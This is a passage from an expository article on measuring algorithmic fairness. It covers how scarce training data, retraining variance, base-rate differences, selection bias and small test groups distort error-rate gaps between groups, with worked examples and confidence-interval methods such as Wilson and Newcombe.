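Both quantities compare classifiers trained on different data. Zhioua and colleagues present them as biases in measuring discrimination, but their test sets were as large as the population, so they measured each classifier's gap with little error. When they report that small training sets "underestimate" discrimination, they mean that a classifier trained on little data has a smaller gap than one trained on more. The smaller gap describes the first classifier well but is a poor prediction of the gap after training on more data.

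Their experiments used three data sets: Adult, COMPAS (reoffending) and a Dutch census. They trained five types of classifier (logistic regression, decision trees, random forests, nearest neighbours and support vector machines) and computed six measures: the gaps in FPR, FNR, TPR, acceptance rate, overall error rate (which they call zero-one loss) and AUC. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative case from the same group. The FNR gap is the TPR gap with its sign reversed, so only five of the measures were distinct.

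For each setting, they drew 30 training sets, trained a classifier on each and averaged the gaps. To study sample size bias, they enlarged the training set, from 10 to 2,000 people in COMPAS. To study underrepresentation bias, they fixed the size (at 1,000, for example) and varied the groups' shares, paying particular attention to shares below 2% and above 98%. Both biases were largest in the extreme settings, and sample size bias faded as the training set grew. *Shedding light on underrepresentation and Sampling Bias in machine learning*, an earlier version of this work, cites a similar result in which imbalance mattered little until it was as extreme as 99.9% to 0.1%.

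The direction of the effect depended on each group's base rate, the share of its members with a positive label. Zhioua and colleagues made versions of the data in which they set these rates. When 90% of men and 10% of women had a positive label, sample size bias reached 38 percentage points, and both small training sets and extreme group shares reduced the gap. When the base rate was 50% for both sexes, sample size bias was close to zero, and extreme group shares widened the gap.

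The likely reason is that the classifiers had sex as a feature. A classifier trained on very little data is unlikely to learn that sex predicts the label, so it hardly uses that feature. With more data, it learns the association and rejects more of the qualified women. Zhioua and colleagues found that sex contributed more to the predictions as the training set grew.

This may also explain their most surprising result, that adding people from the scarce group can widen the gap. They trained classifiers on 100 men and between 2 and 100 women from the Dutch census. As they added women at random, the gap widened on every measure except AUC. Something similar happened when they kept 100 women and added men. The gap narrowed only when they added women with positive labels, which weakened the association between sex and the label in the training data. In the earlier Adult result, removing all unmarried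 people from the training data raised their TPR, which also fits this explanation.

These findings do not apply to every shortage of data. The 38-point figure comes from base rates that few real data sets have. The experiment that added women stopped at 200 people in total, so it does not show what happens when a developer with 50,000 records adds 5,000 from a minority. Zhioua and colleagues make an exception for tasks such as face recognition, where more minority images should help. Chen and colleagues found that more data shrank the FNR gap in the Adult data set, but they had left sex out of the features and kept the original labels. A shortage can therefore make a gap larger or smaller than it would be with better data, and a developer who does not know which features the classifier relies on has little basis for guessing which.

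### Why a steady measure can mislead

Zhioua and colleagues recommend comparing AUC or overall error when training data are scarce, because gaps in those measures changed less as the training data varied. However, a measure can also stay stable because it does not capture what is changing.

Suppose again that 90% of men and 10% of women have a positive label, and that sex is the only feature that helps predict it. A classifier with too little data might guess at random. With more data, it would learn to accept every man and reject every woman.

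| | Random guessing: men | Random guessing: women | Decides by sex: men | Decides by sex: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| FPR | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Overall error | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gaps in overall error and AUC are zero throughout, even though the second classifier rejects every qualified woman. The error gap is zero because that classifier misclassifies the 10% of men who are unqualified and the 10% of women who are qualified. The AUC gap is zero because the classifier cannot rank people within either group. An auditor worried about qualified women still needs the TPR, however much it varies with the training data.

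The recommendation is also inconsistent. In their conclusion, Zhioua and colleagues name equalized odds as one of the steadier measures, but it compares true positive rates and false positive rates, which were less steady in their experiments.

### Retraining on the same data

Averaging over 30 classifiers hides how much they differ, and a company usually deploys just one. In one experiment in *Shedding light on underrepresentation and Sampling Bias in machine learning*, a model predicted law students' grades. With fewer than 20 training examples, variance was large enough to reverse the sample size bias, from against women to in their favour.

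Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied this variation with more realistic training sets. They trained 101 classifiers on random resamples of the same training data and applied them all to the same test set. For each person, they computed self-consistency, the probability that two of the classifiers agree:

self-consistency = 1 − 2 B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Here B is the number of classifiers, and B₀ and B₁ are the numbers that predict labels 0 and 1. Unanimous predictions score 1 and an even split scores about 0.5. If 83 of the 101 classifiers predict one label and 18 the other, the score is 0.70. With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the people scored below 0.7 and nearly a quarter scored close to 0.5. For that quarter, the prediction depended almost entirely on which resample the classifier was trained on. Predictions were about equally consistent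 for white and non-white people. In Adult, predictions were less consistent for men, although men outnumber women by about two to one. The smaller group therefore does not always have the higher variance.

The gaps also varied between classifiers with similar overall error rates. Two of the random forests trained on COMPAS had error rates of 36.9% and 36.0%, but the gap in FPR between non-white and white people appears to have been about 23 points with one and almost nothing with the other. These gaps are recalculated from figures that Cooper and colleagues list. They list FPRs of 20.1% for non-white people and 10.1% for white people with the first classifier, and 17.4% and 21.2% with the second. Those figures show the gap changing direction, but the recalculated ones show no clear reversal. The recalculation is needed because the listed FPRs and FNRs add up to the total error, which suggests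 that they are shares of the whole group and not of the people with a given true label. According to the other figures they list, about 51% of the non-white people and 61% of the white people did not reoffend. Dividing the listed FPRs by those shares gives roughly 39% and 17% for the first classifier, and 34% and 35% for the second.

The same correction weakens their conclusion that most common benchmarks are close to fair once one averages over many classifiers. For logistic regression on COMPAS, they report average gaps of 2.1 points in FPR and 2.4 in FNR, but the corrected gaps are about 8 and 16 points.

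The random forests in the COMPAS comparison also did not all have the same test set. The three widest FPR gaps against non-white people all came from the same train-test split, so the choice of test set probably explains part of the range.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, isolated the effect of training by keeping the test recordings fixed. They adapted a speech recognition model to the same 460 hours of speech six times, changing only the random seed, which affects things like the order of the training examples. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the highest and lowest word error rates were 4.68 points apart. The 95% confidence interval for a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. On new recordings similar to the training data, the six runs differed by just 0.04 points, so a routine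 accuracy check would not have revealed the variation for Black speakers.

A larger test set does not reduce the variation between seeds. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded a test of accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the confidence interval for the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates became nine times narrower, but the variation between seeds barely changed. Increasing the training data from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech increased this variation, while training on 960 hours of more varied speech generally reduced it but did not eliminate it, so more data alone may not be enough. The researchers did not vary any group's share of the training data, so the experiment cannot show whether scarcity makes gaps less stable.

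An auditor describing the classifier a company currently uses can ignore this variation. If the company retrains every month, though, last month's gap describes a classifier that is no longer in use. Researchers who want to show that one training method is fairer than another need several runs of each. In the speech experiment, Ginjala and colleagues took the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among ethnic groups and divided it by the overall error rate. They estimated that two single runs would have to differ by more than 0.30 on this measure to exceed the difference that a change of seed could produce.

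## Can error rates differ between groups when data are plentiful?

Some of the learning curves in the last section levelled off at a gap that no amount of data would remove. Even a classifier that is as good as its features allow can have such a gap, because its TPR and FPR depend on how risk is spread within each group as well as on how well it predicts.

### Correct scores, unequal error rates

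Suppose a classifier gives everyone a score of either 0.2 or 0.8 and predicts a positive label for anyone who scores above 0.5. The scores are calibrated in both groups, so 20% of the people who score 0.2 and 80% of the people who score 0.8 have a positive label. Half of group A and a fifth of group B score 0.8. With 1,000 people in each group, the results are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
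|---|---|---|
| People scoring 0.8 | 500 | 200 |
| People scoring 0.2 | 500 | 800 |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| False negatives | 100 | 160 |
| True negatives | 400 | 640 |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| TPR | 80% | 50% |
| FPR | 20% | 5.9% |

The classifier labels 80% of each group correctly, but it misses half of the positives in group B and only a fifth of those in group A. These rates would be the same with a million people in each group. If the features cannot distinguish between people with the same score, no other classifier using those features would make fewer mistakes, so all of the error is noise as defined in the last section.

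More generally, write p(r) for the share of a group whose probability of a positive label is r. With a cut-off of t,

TPR = (sum of r × p(r) for r above t) / (sum of r × p(r) for all r)

FPR = (sum of (1 − r) × p(r) for r above t) / (sum of (1 − r) × p(r) for all r)

Both error rates depend on a group's whole distribution of risk. The base rate is the average of that distribution, so two groups with different base rates must have different distributions.

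*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) proves a related conflict. Unless a classifier is perfect, it cannot have the same false discovery rate, FPR and TPR in two groups with different base rates. This follows from the definitions:

FPR = base rate / (1 − base rate) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × TPR

where FDR is the false discovery rate, the share of positive predictions that are wrong. In the example the FDR is 20% in both groups. The formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 5.9% for group B.

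Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, shows that under two conditions the group with the higher base rate has both a higher TPR and a higher FPR at every cut-off that splits both groups. The scores must be calibrated, with higher scores meaning higher risk, and the ratio of one group's share at each score to the other's must never fall as the score rises. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, roughly meets both conditions for Black and white defendants.

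### Equal error rates, unequal accuracy

The reverse can also happen. If the TPR is 0.9 and the FPR is 0.3 in both groups, there is no disparate mistreatment in the sense of equalized odds. But with a base rate of 50% in one group and 10% in the other, the accuracies are

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 80%

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 72%

The classifier recognises positives better than negatives, and the second group has more negatives. An auditor who compared only accuracy would find a gap here but none in the first example, even though qualified members of group B were far more likely to be rejected there.

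This contradicts Proposition 5.3 in the survey by Makhlouf and colleagues, which states that equalized odds always implies equal overall accuracy. The proposition also states that accuracy is always equal when positive predictions are equally reliable in both groups and negative predictions are too, which is also false. If positive predictions are right 90% of the time and negative ones 70% in both groups, accuracy is 80% in a group where half the people receive a positive prediction and 72% in a group where a tenth do.

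### Is such a gap unfair?

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that error rates are poor measures of fairness for this reason. They would judge a decision rule by whether it applies the same standard to everyone. For pretrial detention, that means estimating each defendant's risk as accurately as possible and detaining everyone above one threshold, set by weighing the cost of detention against the benefit of preventing a crime. In their view, fairness depends on how the rule treats people close to the threshold, but error rates also count people far from it, a problem known as infra-marginality.

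Corbett-Davies and Goel's main example uses COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. With a single threshold of 25%, Black defendants have the higher FPR. The optimal thresholds for equalizing the FPRs are 17% and 31%. The paper assigns the 17% threshold to Black defendants, but this must be a slip, since a lower threshold would raise that group's FPR further and the paper later calls the white threshold too strict. With the figures swapped, a judge would detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 28% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this can hurt both groups, because it jails lower-risk white defendants, while much of the harm from releasing higher-risk Black defendants falls on Black communities.

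In the example with two scores, equalizing the groups' TPRs would mean raising group B's from 50% to 80%. To do this, the classifier would have to accept 60% of group B's members who score 0.2, chosen at random. The group's FPR would rise from 5.9% to 62%, and its accuracy would fall from 80% to 51%.

An FPR can also fall for bad reasons. Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the risk scores of Black defendants by grouping low-risk people with high-risk people and giving them all the average score. The FPRs became equal only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.57 instead of 0.76. Policing can also lower the FPR. If courts detain 200 of 1,000 defendants who would not reoffend, the FPR is 20%. If police then arrest another 1,000 low-risk people and courts release them all, the FPR drops to 10% without making anyone better off.

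The usual reply is that mistakes burden people whatever their cause. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* describes the complaint that COMPAS burdens Black offenders with more false positives, and *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) notes that predictions of higher risk lead to stricter penalties. Makhlouf and colleagues call it "clearly unfair" if face recognition flags innocent people from one group much more often. A qualified member of group B faces a 50% chance of rejection, against 20% in group A, even though the scores are calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that differences in base rates may themselves result from past discrimination.

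In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which is 1 to 1 in group A and 1 to 4 in group B. She argues that unequal ratios are a reason to suspect unfairness but do not constitute it, and that more accurate algorithms would reduce the problem. Perfect predictions would remove every gap, but the blurring experiment run in reverse shows that better information can widen an FPR gap before predictions become perfect.

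The criticism is stronger against forcing error rates to be equal than against measuring them. It also assumes that the risk scores are accurate, which is least safe for a group with little training data. Suppose a classifier was trained on too few members of group B to tell high-risk members from low-risk ones, and gave everyone in the group the average score of 0.32. The scores would still be calibrated, and everyone would face the same threshold, but the classifier would reject every qualified member of the group. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a similar problem in lending, where a bank bases its scores only on postcodes and ignores applicants' income and credit history.

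In a 2023 expansion of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues mention an Idaho bill that would have required equal error rates for pretrial risk tools. The bill did not pass.

### How the groups differ

Whether the best possible predictor has equal error rates depends on what differs between the groups. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) analyze this in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* for predictors whose score equals the probability of a positive label given their inputs.

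- Under covariate shift, the groups have different features, but people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label. The example with two scores fits this description if the scores stand for two kinds of applicant.
- Under outcome shift, the features are distributed identically, but the same features imply different chances. In the earlier blood-protein example, a level of 0.6 meant disease in the majority but not in the minority.
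- Under label shift, the base rates differ, but people with the same true label have similar features in both groups. For example, a disease may be more common in one group but cause the same symptoms in both.

| | Are equal TPRs and FPRs guaranteed if the predictor uses only the features? | And if it also uses group membership? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | No | No |
| Outcome shift | No | No |
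| Label shift | Yes | No |

"No" means that the groups' error rates can be equal but need not be. For example, a predictor that makes no mistakes has equal rates under any shift. Under label shift, any classifier that uses only the features, even a bad one, has equal rates because sick people's features have the same distribution in both groups, and so do healthy people's.

Adding group membership as a feature can break this equality. Suppose the only other feature is a test with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, and the disease affects 50% of one group and 10% of the other. A person who tests positive has a 75% chance of being ill in the first group but only 25% in the second. With a cut-off of 0.5, the best predictor that uses group membership classifies everyone in the second group as healthy. Accuracy in that group rises from 72% to 90%, but the TPR falls from 90% to zero. Lowering the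 cut-off to 0.2, which makes sense if missing the disease is worse than a false alarm, makes the rates equal again.

Pfohl and colleagues tested their theory on artificial data, training each model on 50,000 cases and testing it on 20,000. The results generally matched the theory. Using group membership improved the probability estimates except under covariate shift or when the features already revealed the group, but it often improved either the TPR or the FPR while worsening the other.

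They also used census survey data from California to predict whether workers earned over $50,000 and whether people with low incomes had public health insurance. The income data covered about 950,000 people in six racial and ethnic groups, the smallest with 8,910 members. The share earning over $50,000 ranged from 20% of Hispanic people to 50% of white people. Differences in features explained more of the performance gaps for income than for insurance, where knowing a person's group improved predictions for nearly every group.

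Under-representation may still have mattered in the smallest group, which combined Native Americans, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders. The model's income scores for this group were miscalibrated. Adding race and ethnicity as a feature did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted this group poorly because the group made up so little of the data.

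### Weighted evaluation

To find out how much of a gap comes from a difference in features, labels or scores, Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with a reweighted version of the whole population. For group B in the example with two scores, the steps are:

1. Choose what to control for. Here it is the kind of applicant, which is also the score.
2. Estimate the probability that a person of each kind belongs to group B. It is 800/1,300 = 0.62 for people scoring 0.2 and 200/700 = 0.29 for people scoring 0.8.
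3. Count everyone in both groups with that probability as their weight. The weighted population has the equivalent of 800 people scoring 0.2 and 200 scoring 0.8, the same mix as group B.
4. Compute the TPR for the weighted population and subtract it from group B's own TPR.

Without weights, the TPR for the whole population is 68%, 18 points above group B's. Weighting lowers it to 50%, the same as group B's. The gap therefore comes from the mix of applicants, and applicants of the same kind fare equally well in both groups.

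In the blood-protein example, both groups have the same spread of protein levels, so controlling for the level does not change the error rates. With a cut-off of 0.5, the rate is still 20% for the minority and 2% for the whole population. The classifier makes different mistakes on people with the same features, which suggests that a single rule does not suit both groups.

But a gap that the features explain may still be avoidable. Suppose that in both groups, a classifier is right about 90% of people under 80 and 60% of people over 80. Suppose also that its accuracy differs by age only because its training data included few people over 80. If half of the minority and a tenth of the majority are over 80, its accuracy is 75% for the minority and 87% for the majority. Age explains the whole gap, yet more training data on people over 80 might remove it. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method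 cannot distinguish a poor fit caused by under-representation from a difference that even the best predictor would have.

The method also needs some overlap between groups. If the features reveal who is in group B, its members get weights close to one and everyone else gets weights close to zero. The method then compares group B with itself, and the difference is about zero however badly the classifier works. This would happen with the chest X-rays in the deletion experiments, because a model could identify gender from them almost perfectly. The weights must also be well estimated, and the test data must have accurate labels and represent the people on whom the classifier will be used.

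### When the sampled members are unlike the rest

Even a large test set can misrepresent a group, as in the earlier example of a hospital that recorded minority patients only when they were severely ill. Suppose a classifier detects 95% of severe cases of a disease and 50% of mild ones, and 30% of the sick people in each group have severe cases. The true TPR is then 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 50% = 63.5% in both groups. But if 90% of the sick minority patients in the test data had severe cases, their measured TPR would be 90.5%, giving them a false 27-point advantage.

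With 100 sick minority patients, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way. With 10,000 from the same source it would be about 0.6 points, but the estimate would still centre on 90.5%. De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues (2025) write in *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?* that such errors "do not vanish with increasing dataset sizes".

The way patients are selected determines which measures are wrong. If a hospital keeps the records of a random half of its sick patients and a random tenth of its healthy ones, the TPR and FPR are still right on average, because the TPR uses only sick patients and the FPR only healthy ones. The accuracy is wrong because sick patients are overrepresented. If the hospital selects patients by severity, the TPR is also distorted. A model trained on the selected patients can still learn the right probability for each patient if severity is fully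 recorded among the features, but the error rates measured on those patients are wrong for the whole group.

Reweighting can correct the TPR if the auditor knows the true mix of cases. Each severe case would count as 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 of a person and each mild case as 0.7/0.1 = 7 people, which brings the estimate back to 63.5%. This works only if the sample contains some mild cases and the classifier does equally well on those cases and on the mild cases the sample missed. A sample of 100 sick patients would have only about ten mild cases, so the corrected estimate would depend heavily on each of them.

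Auditors seldom know the true mix. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues estimate it from a second dataset that has no labels but represents the population. Because no method can correct for arbitrary selection, they assume that the people with each label fall into several overlapping clusters, and that selection changes only how common each cluster is. An algorithm estimates the clusters from both datasets. It then weights each labelled person by how common similar people are in the population, compared with the labelled sample, among group members with the same label.

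One version of the method uses only labelled people from the group. Another reweights labelled people from all groups to resemble the group, which helps when the group is small but assumes that all groups share the same clusters. This second version works even if the labelled data do not record group membership.

The researchers tested both versions on artificial datasets of 25,000 cases, in which they could control the selection. When selection was strongest, the uncorrected gaps were off by 25 to 40 percentage points on average, while the corrected gaps were much closer to the true values. When the minority had about 125 labelled cases, the version that uses only the group's own labels did slightly worse on TPR and FPR gaps than an existing method that ignores selection bias. The test favoured the researchers' approach, because the artificial data met its assumptions and they gave the algorithm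 the number of clusters to look for.

They then applied the version that uses all groups to MutPred2, a tool that predicts whether a genetic variant causes disease. The labelled variants came from a patient database that often omits ancestry, and the unlabelled ones from a database of the general population. The largest estimated TPR gap was only 1.1 points, between variants seen only in people of European (non-Finnish) ancestry and those seen only in people of African ancestry. Nobody knows the true gap, so this result cannot show whether the correction worked. The estimate also depends on the general database being representative.

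## How does a small test group distort the measured gap?

Test data can represent every group fairly but include few people from one of them. The classifier's true error rates are fixed because the classifier doesn't change, but the rates an auditor measures would differ in another random sample of the same size.

### Fifteen cases out of sixty people

A hospital tests a disease classifier on 60 minority patients and 3,000 majority patients. In each group 25% have the disease, which is 15 minority patients and 750 majority patients. The TPR depends only on these ill patients (the true positives plus the false negatives), so the 45 healthy minority patients don't affect it. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) gives the usual formula for the TPR gap, which divides by the number of labelled positives in each group rather than the group's size.

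The classifier catches 9 of the 15 ill minority patients (60%) and 600 of the 750 ill majority patients (80%), a gap of 20 percentage points. The standard error of the gap, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the measured TPRs, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of ill patients. Here that is

√(0.8 × 0.2/750 + 0.6 × 0.4/15) = √(0.0002 + 0.0160) = 0.127

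The simple 95% confidence interval, also called the Wald interval, is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here that is 20 ± 25 points, which runs from about 5 points in the minority's favour to 45 points against it.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the minority group. Testing the classifier on a million more majority patients would reduce the margin only from 25.0 to 24.8 points. But if the classifier had caught just one fewer minority patient, 8 of the 15, the gap would have been 27 points with an interval from 1 to 52, and the hospital would have called it statistically significant. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) describes how error rates jump like this in small groups. With 15 cases, the TPR can take only 16 values, each 6.7 points from the next.

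### Why the simple interval fails, and what to use instead

The simple formula estimates the noise from the measured rate, which is itself noisy. The estimate is badly off when the measured rate is near 0% or 100%. If the classifier caught all 15 ill minority patients, the minority's term in the formula would be zero, and the hospital would report a gap of 20 points in the minority's favour with a margin of only 3 points. But a classifier with a true TPR of 80% would catch all 15 about 3.5% of the time. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) warns that if a training method uses this formula to decide which gaps are significant, a few tiny groups can dominate the result.

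The Wilson interval avoids the problem by working backwards from possible true rates. A true rate p belongs in the interval if the measured rate is within 1.96 standard errors of it, with the standard error calculated from p:

|measured rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 9 out of 15, a true TPR of 80% just qualifies, since the difference is 20 points and the allowance is 20.2. A true TPR of 81% does not, because the difference is 21 points and the allowance is 19.9. Solving for p gives both limits at once. With x successes out of n, measured rate p̂ = x/n and z = 1.96, they are

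(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z√n/(n + z²) × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. Its lower limit for 9 out of 15 is the true rate at which the chance of nine or more successes is 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which the chance of nine or fewer is 2.5%. It covers the true rate at least 95% of the time but is often wider than necessary. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call it "wastefully conservative". For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, which comes from Bayesian statistics and gives similar results.

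| 95% interval | 9 of 15 caught | 15 of 15 caught | How often it contains a true TPR of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% to 85% | 100% to 100% | 81% |
| Wilson | 36% to 80% | 80% to 100% | 98% |
| Exact | 32% to 84% | 78% to 100% | 98% |
| Jeffreys | 35% to 81% | 85% to 100% | 95% |

When the classifier catches 9 out of 15, the intervals hardly differ. The simple interval performs poorly mainly in samples where the classifier happens to catch 14 or all 15, because the interval is then too narrow and lies entirely above 80%.

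The simple interval's coverage also does not improve steadily with more data. Brown and colleagues calculate that when the true rate is 50%, the interval contains it 95% of the time with 17 cases, but only 90% with 18 and 92% with 40. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and found that the simple interval's coverage was only 92.5% even with 100 cases. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) scored methods on coverage and width, and the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals did best on simulated yes-or-no data.

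Many auditors use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test data with replacement and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) used it in an audit of early warning systems, where one group had only 42 people in the test set. The audit kept each method's learned parameters fixed, so the intervals showed only the uncertainty due to the test sample. But Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are also too narrow in small samples. If the classifier catches 15 out of 15 people, it catches everyone in every resample too, so the interval again has no width.

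For a gap, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, describe a method by Newcombe that combines the two groups' Wilson intervals. The majority's runs from 77.0% to 82.7% and the minority's from 35.7% to 80.2%. For each end of the gap's interval, the method takes the distances from the measured rates to the relevant limits and combines them as a root of squares:

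lower limit = 20 − √((80 − 77.0)² + (80.2 − 60)²) = −0.4 points

upper limit = 20 + √((82.7 − 80)² + (60 − 35.7)²) = 44 points

This interval barely includes zero, while the simple one extended 5 points past it. A third method, Agresti–Caffo, adds one success and one failure to each group before applying the simple formula, and gives an interval of −2 to 45 points. With a group this small, the choice of method can determine whether a gap counts as significant, so an auditor should choose one before seeing the results.

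Fagerland and colleagues found that the simple interval for a difference between two rates generally needs about 100 cases in each group and does worse when the groups are unequal in size. Newcombe's interval did well in most cases, even with ten cases in each group. None of the methods is very reliable in small samples if both rates are close to 0% or 100%.

### Why chance makes absolute gaps too large

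If the classifier's true TPR is 80% in both groups, the measured gap is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and it averages zero. Many audits, however, report the size of the gap without its direction. Errors in opposite directions then no longer cancel out. With 15 and 750 ill patients, the expected absolute gap is about 8 points even though the true gap is zero:

expected absolute gap ≈ 0.8 × standard error = 0.8 × √(0.16/15 + 0.16/750) = 0.083

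The distortion shrinks as the true gap grows. The expected absolute gap is about 13 points when the true gap is 10 (a true minority TPR of 70%), and about 21 points when the true gap is 20 (a true minority TPR of 60%). When the true gap is large, the measured gap rarely has the wrong sign, so taking its absolute value changes little.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the same problem affects the usual ways of summarising differences among several groups. One such summary is the mean absolute deviation, which averages how far each group's measured rate is from the mean of all the groups. Their proof relies on Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of an absolute value is at least the absolute value of the average. Write Y for a group's measured rate, μ for its true rate, and Ȳ and μ̄ for the means across groups. Then

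average of |Y − Ȳ| ≥ |average of (Y − Ȳ)| = |μ − μ̄|

The left side is larger whenever chance can change the sign of Y − Ȳ. For the variance across groups, they derive the exact size of the error:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the groups' rates

The correction is to subtract an estimate of the last term. With two groups, the variance is half the squared gap, so the correction amounts to subtracting the squared standard error of the gap from the squared gap. In the 15-case example,

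0.20² − 0.127² = 0.040 − 0.016 = 0.024

The square root is 0.154, so the gap falls from 20 points to about 15. If the classifier had caught 11 of the 15, the result would have been negative, and Lum and colleagues replace negative values with zero. This brings back some of the upward bias, because it removes the low estimates and keeps the high ones. They also estimate each group's squared standard error as Y(1 − Y)/n, which is slightly too low on average. Dividing by n − 1 instead would fix this, raising the estimate by about 7% with 15 cases.

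The measured rates already contain one round of chance error, and bootstrap resampling adds another. Lum and colleagues therefore propose a "double-corrected" estimate, which subtracts roughly twice as much from each resample. They tested it on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. In some simulations every group had a true rate of 80%, and in others the true rates ranged from 10% to 90%. The table shows how often the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance, with ranges covering groups of equal and unequal sizes.

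| | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups truly equal | 0% | 0% | 99% to 100% |
| Groups truly different | 10% to 15% | 60% to 68% | 93% to 95% |

Without correction, an auditor would have found a disparity every time the groups were equal. The intervals missed the true gap of zero because almost every resample shows some variation between groups, even when none exists.

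### The largest gap among many groups

Audits with many groups often report the difference between the highest and lowest rates. Even if every group has a true TPR of 80%, the measured rates will differ by chance, and the expected difference between the highest and lowest grows with the number of groups.

| Number of groups | Expected largest gap, 15 positives per group | Expected largest gap, 150 positives per group |
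|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 24 points | 8 points |
| 10 | 31 points | 10 points |
| 20 | 37 points | 12 points |

Dividing the same people into more groups makes each group smaller, which increases the error further. Lum and colleagues simulated this by dividing 5,000 people into between 5 and 150 equal groups. All six summary measures they tested were too high, and the error grew with the number of groups. A classifier could therefore seem less fair by language than by age only because there are more languages than age bands. The variance is less prone to this than the largest gap because its excess is an average over groups, so adding more groups of the same size does not increase it.

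Lum and colleagues also trained a classifier on the Adult income data and compared its TPR across five racial groups and eight age groups. The smallest racial group had about 130 people in the test data (0.9%), and the smallest age group had about 15 (0.1%). Only some of them had high incomes, and TPR is calculated from those people alone. For both race and age, the uncorrected interval for the variance excluded zero, but the double-corrected interval included it. The apparent disparities could have been due to chance, although the data do not show that they were.

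*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a measure called significant excess, which counts only the part of a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. A group's significant excess is the distance from zero to the nearer end of its gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. The 20-point gap in the 15-case example therefore counts as zero. The auditor averages the significant excess over all the groups. The measure keeps noise from adding up to apparent unfairness, but a small group adds little to the average unless its gap is very large. A low average may therefore mean that the groups are equal or only that they are small.

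### When a small group hides a real gap

Suppose the classifier misses none of the 15 ill minority patients. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this is (1 − m)^15. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) = 18%

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* uses this formula for drug trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. Even if none of 15 ill patients is missed, the true miss rate could still be as high as 18%, almost the 20% that the hospital measured in the majority. A common shortcut, the rule of three, puts the limit at 3/n, or 20% here. For the TPR, n counts only the ill people in the subgroup. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the shortcut only for samples above 30, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works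 for subgroups, such as age or gender groups.

The limit also holds only if the hospital knows who was ill. If it learns of a missed case only when the patient comes back with worse symptoms, it will record some missed patients as healthy and leave them out of the 15.

An audit can also miss a larger gap. Suppose the true TPRs are 80% for the majority and 60% for the minority, and the hospital measures the majority's correctly. The simple interval excludes zero and shows a gap against the minority only if the classifier catches 8 or fewer of the 15 ill minority patients, which happens 39% of the time. About six audits in ten would therefore find no significant gap, even though the classifier misses ill minority patients at twice the majority's rate.

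A non-significant result therefore does not show that there is no difference. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, points out that an ordinary significance test can provide evidence against equality but not for it. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, criticise studies that treat a second non-significant result as confirmation of the first, since researchers can almost always get one by using a small enough sample. An audit rule that accepted a non-significant gap as evidence of fairness would give companies an incentive to test their classifiers on as few minority patients as possible.

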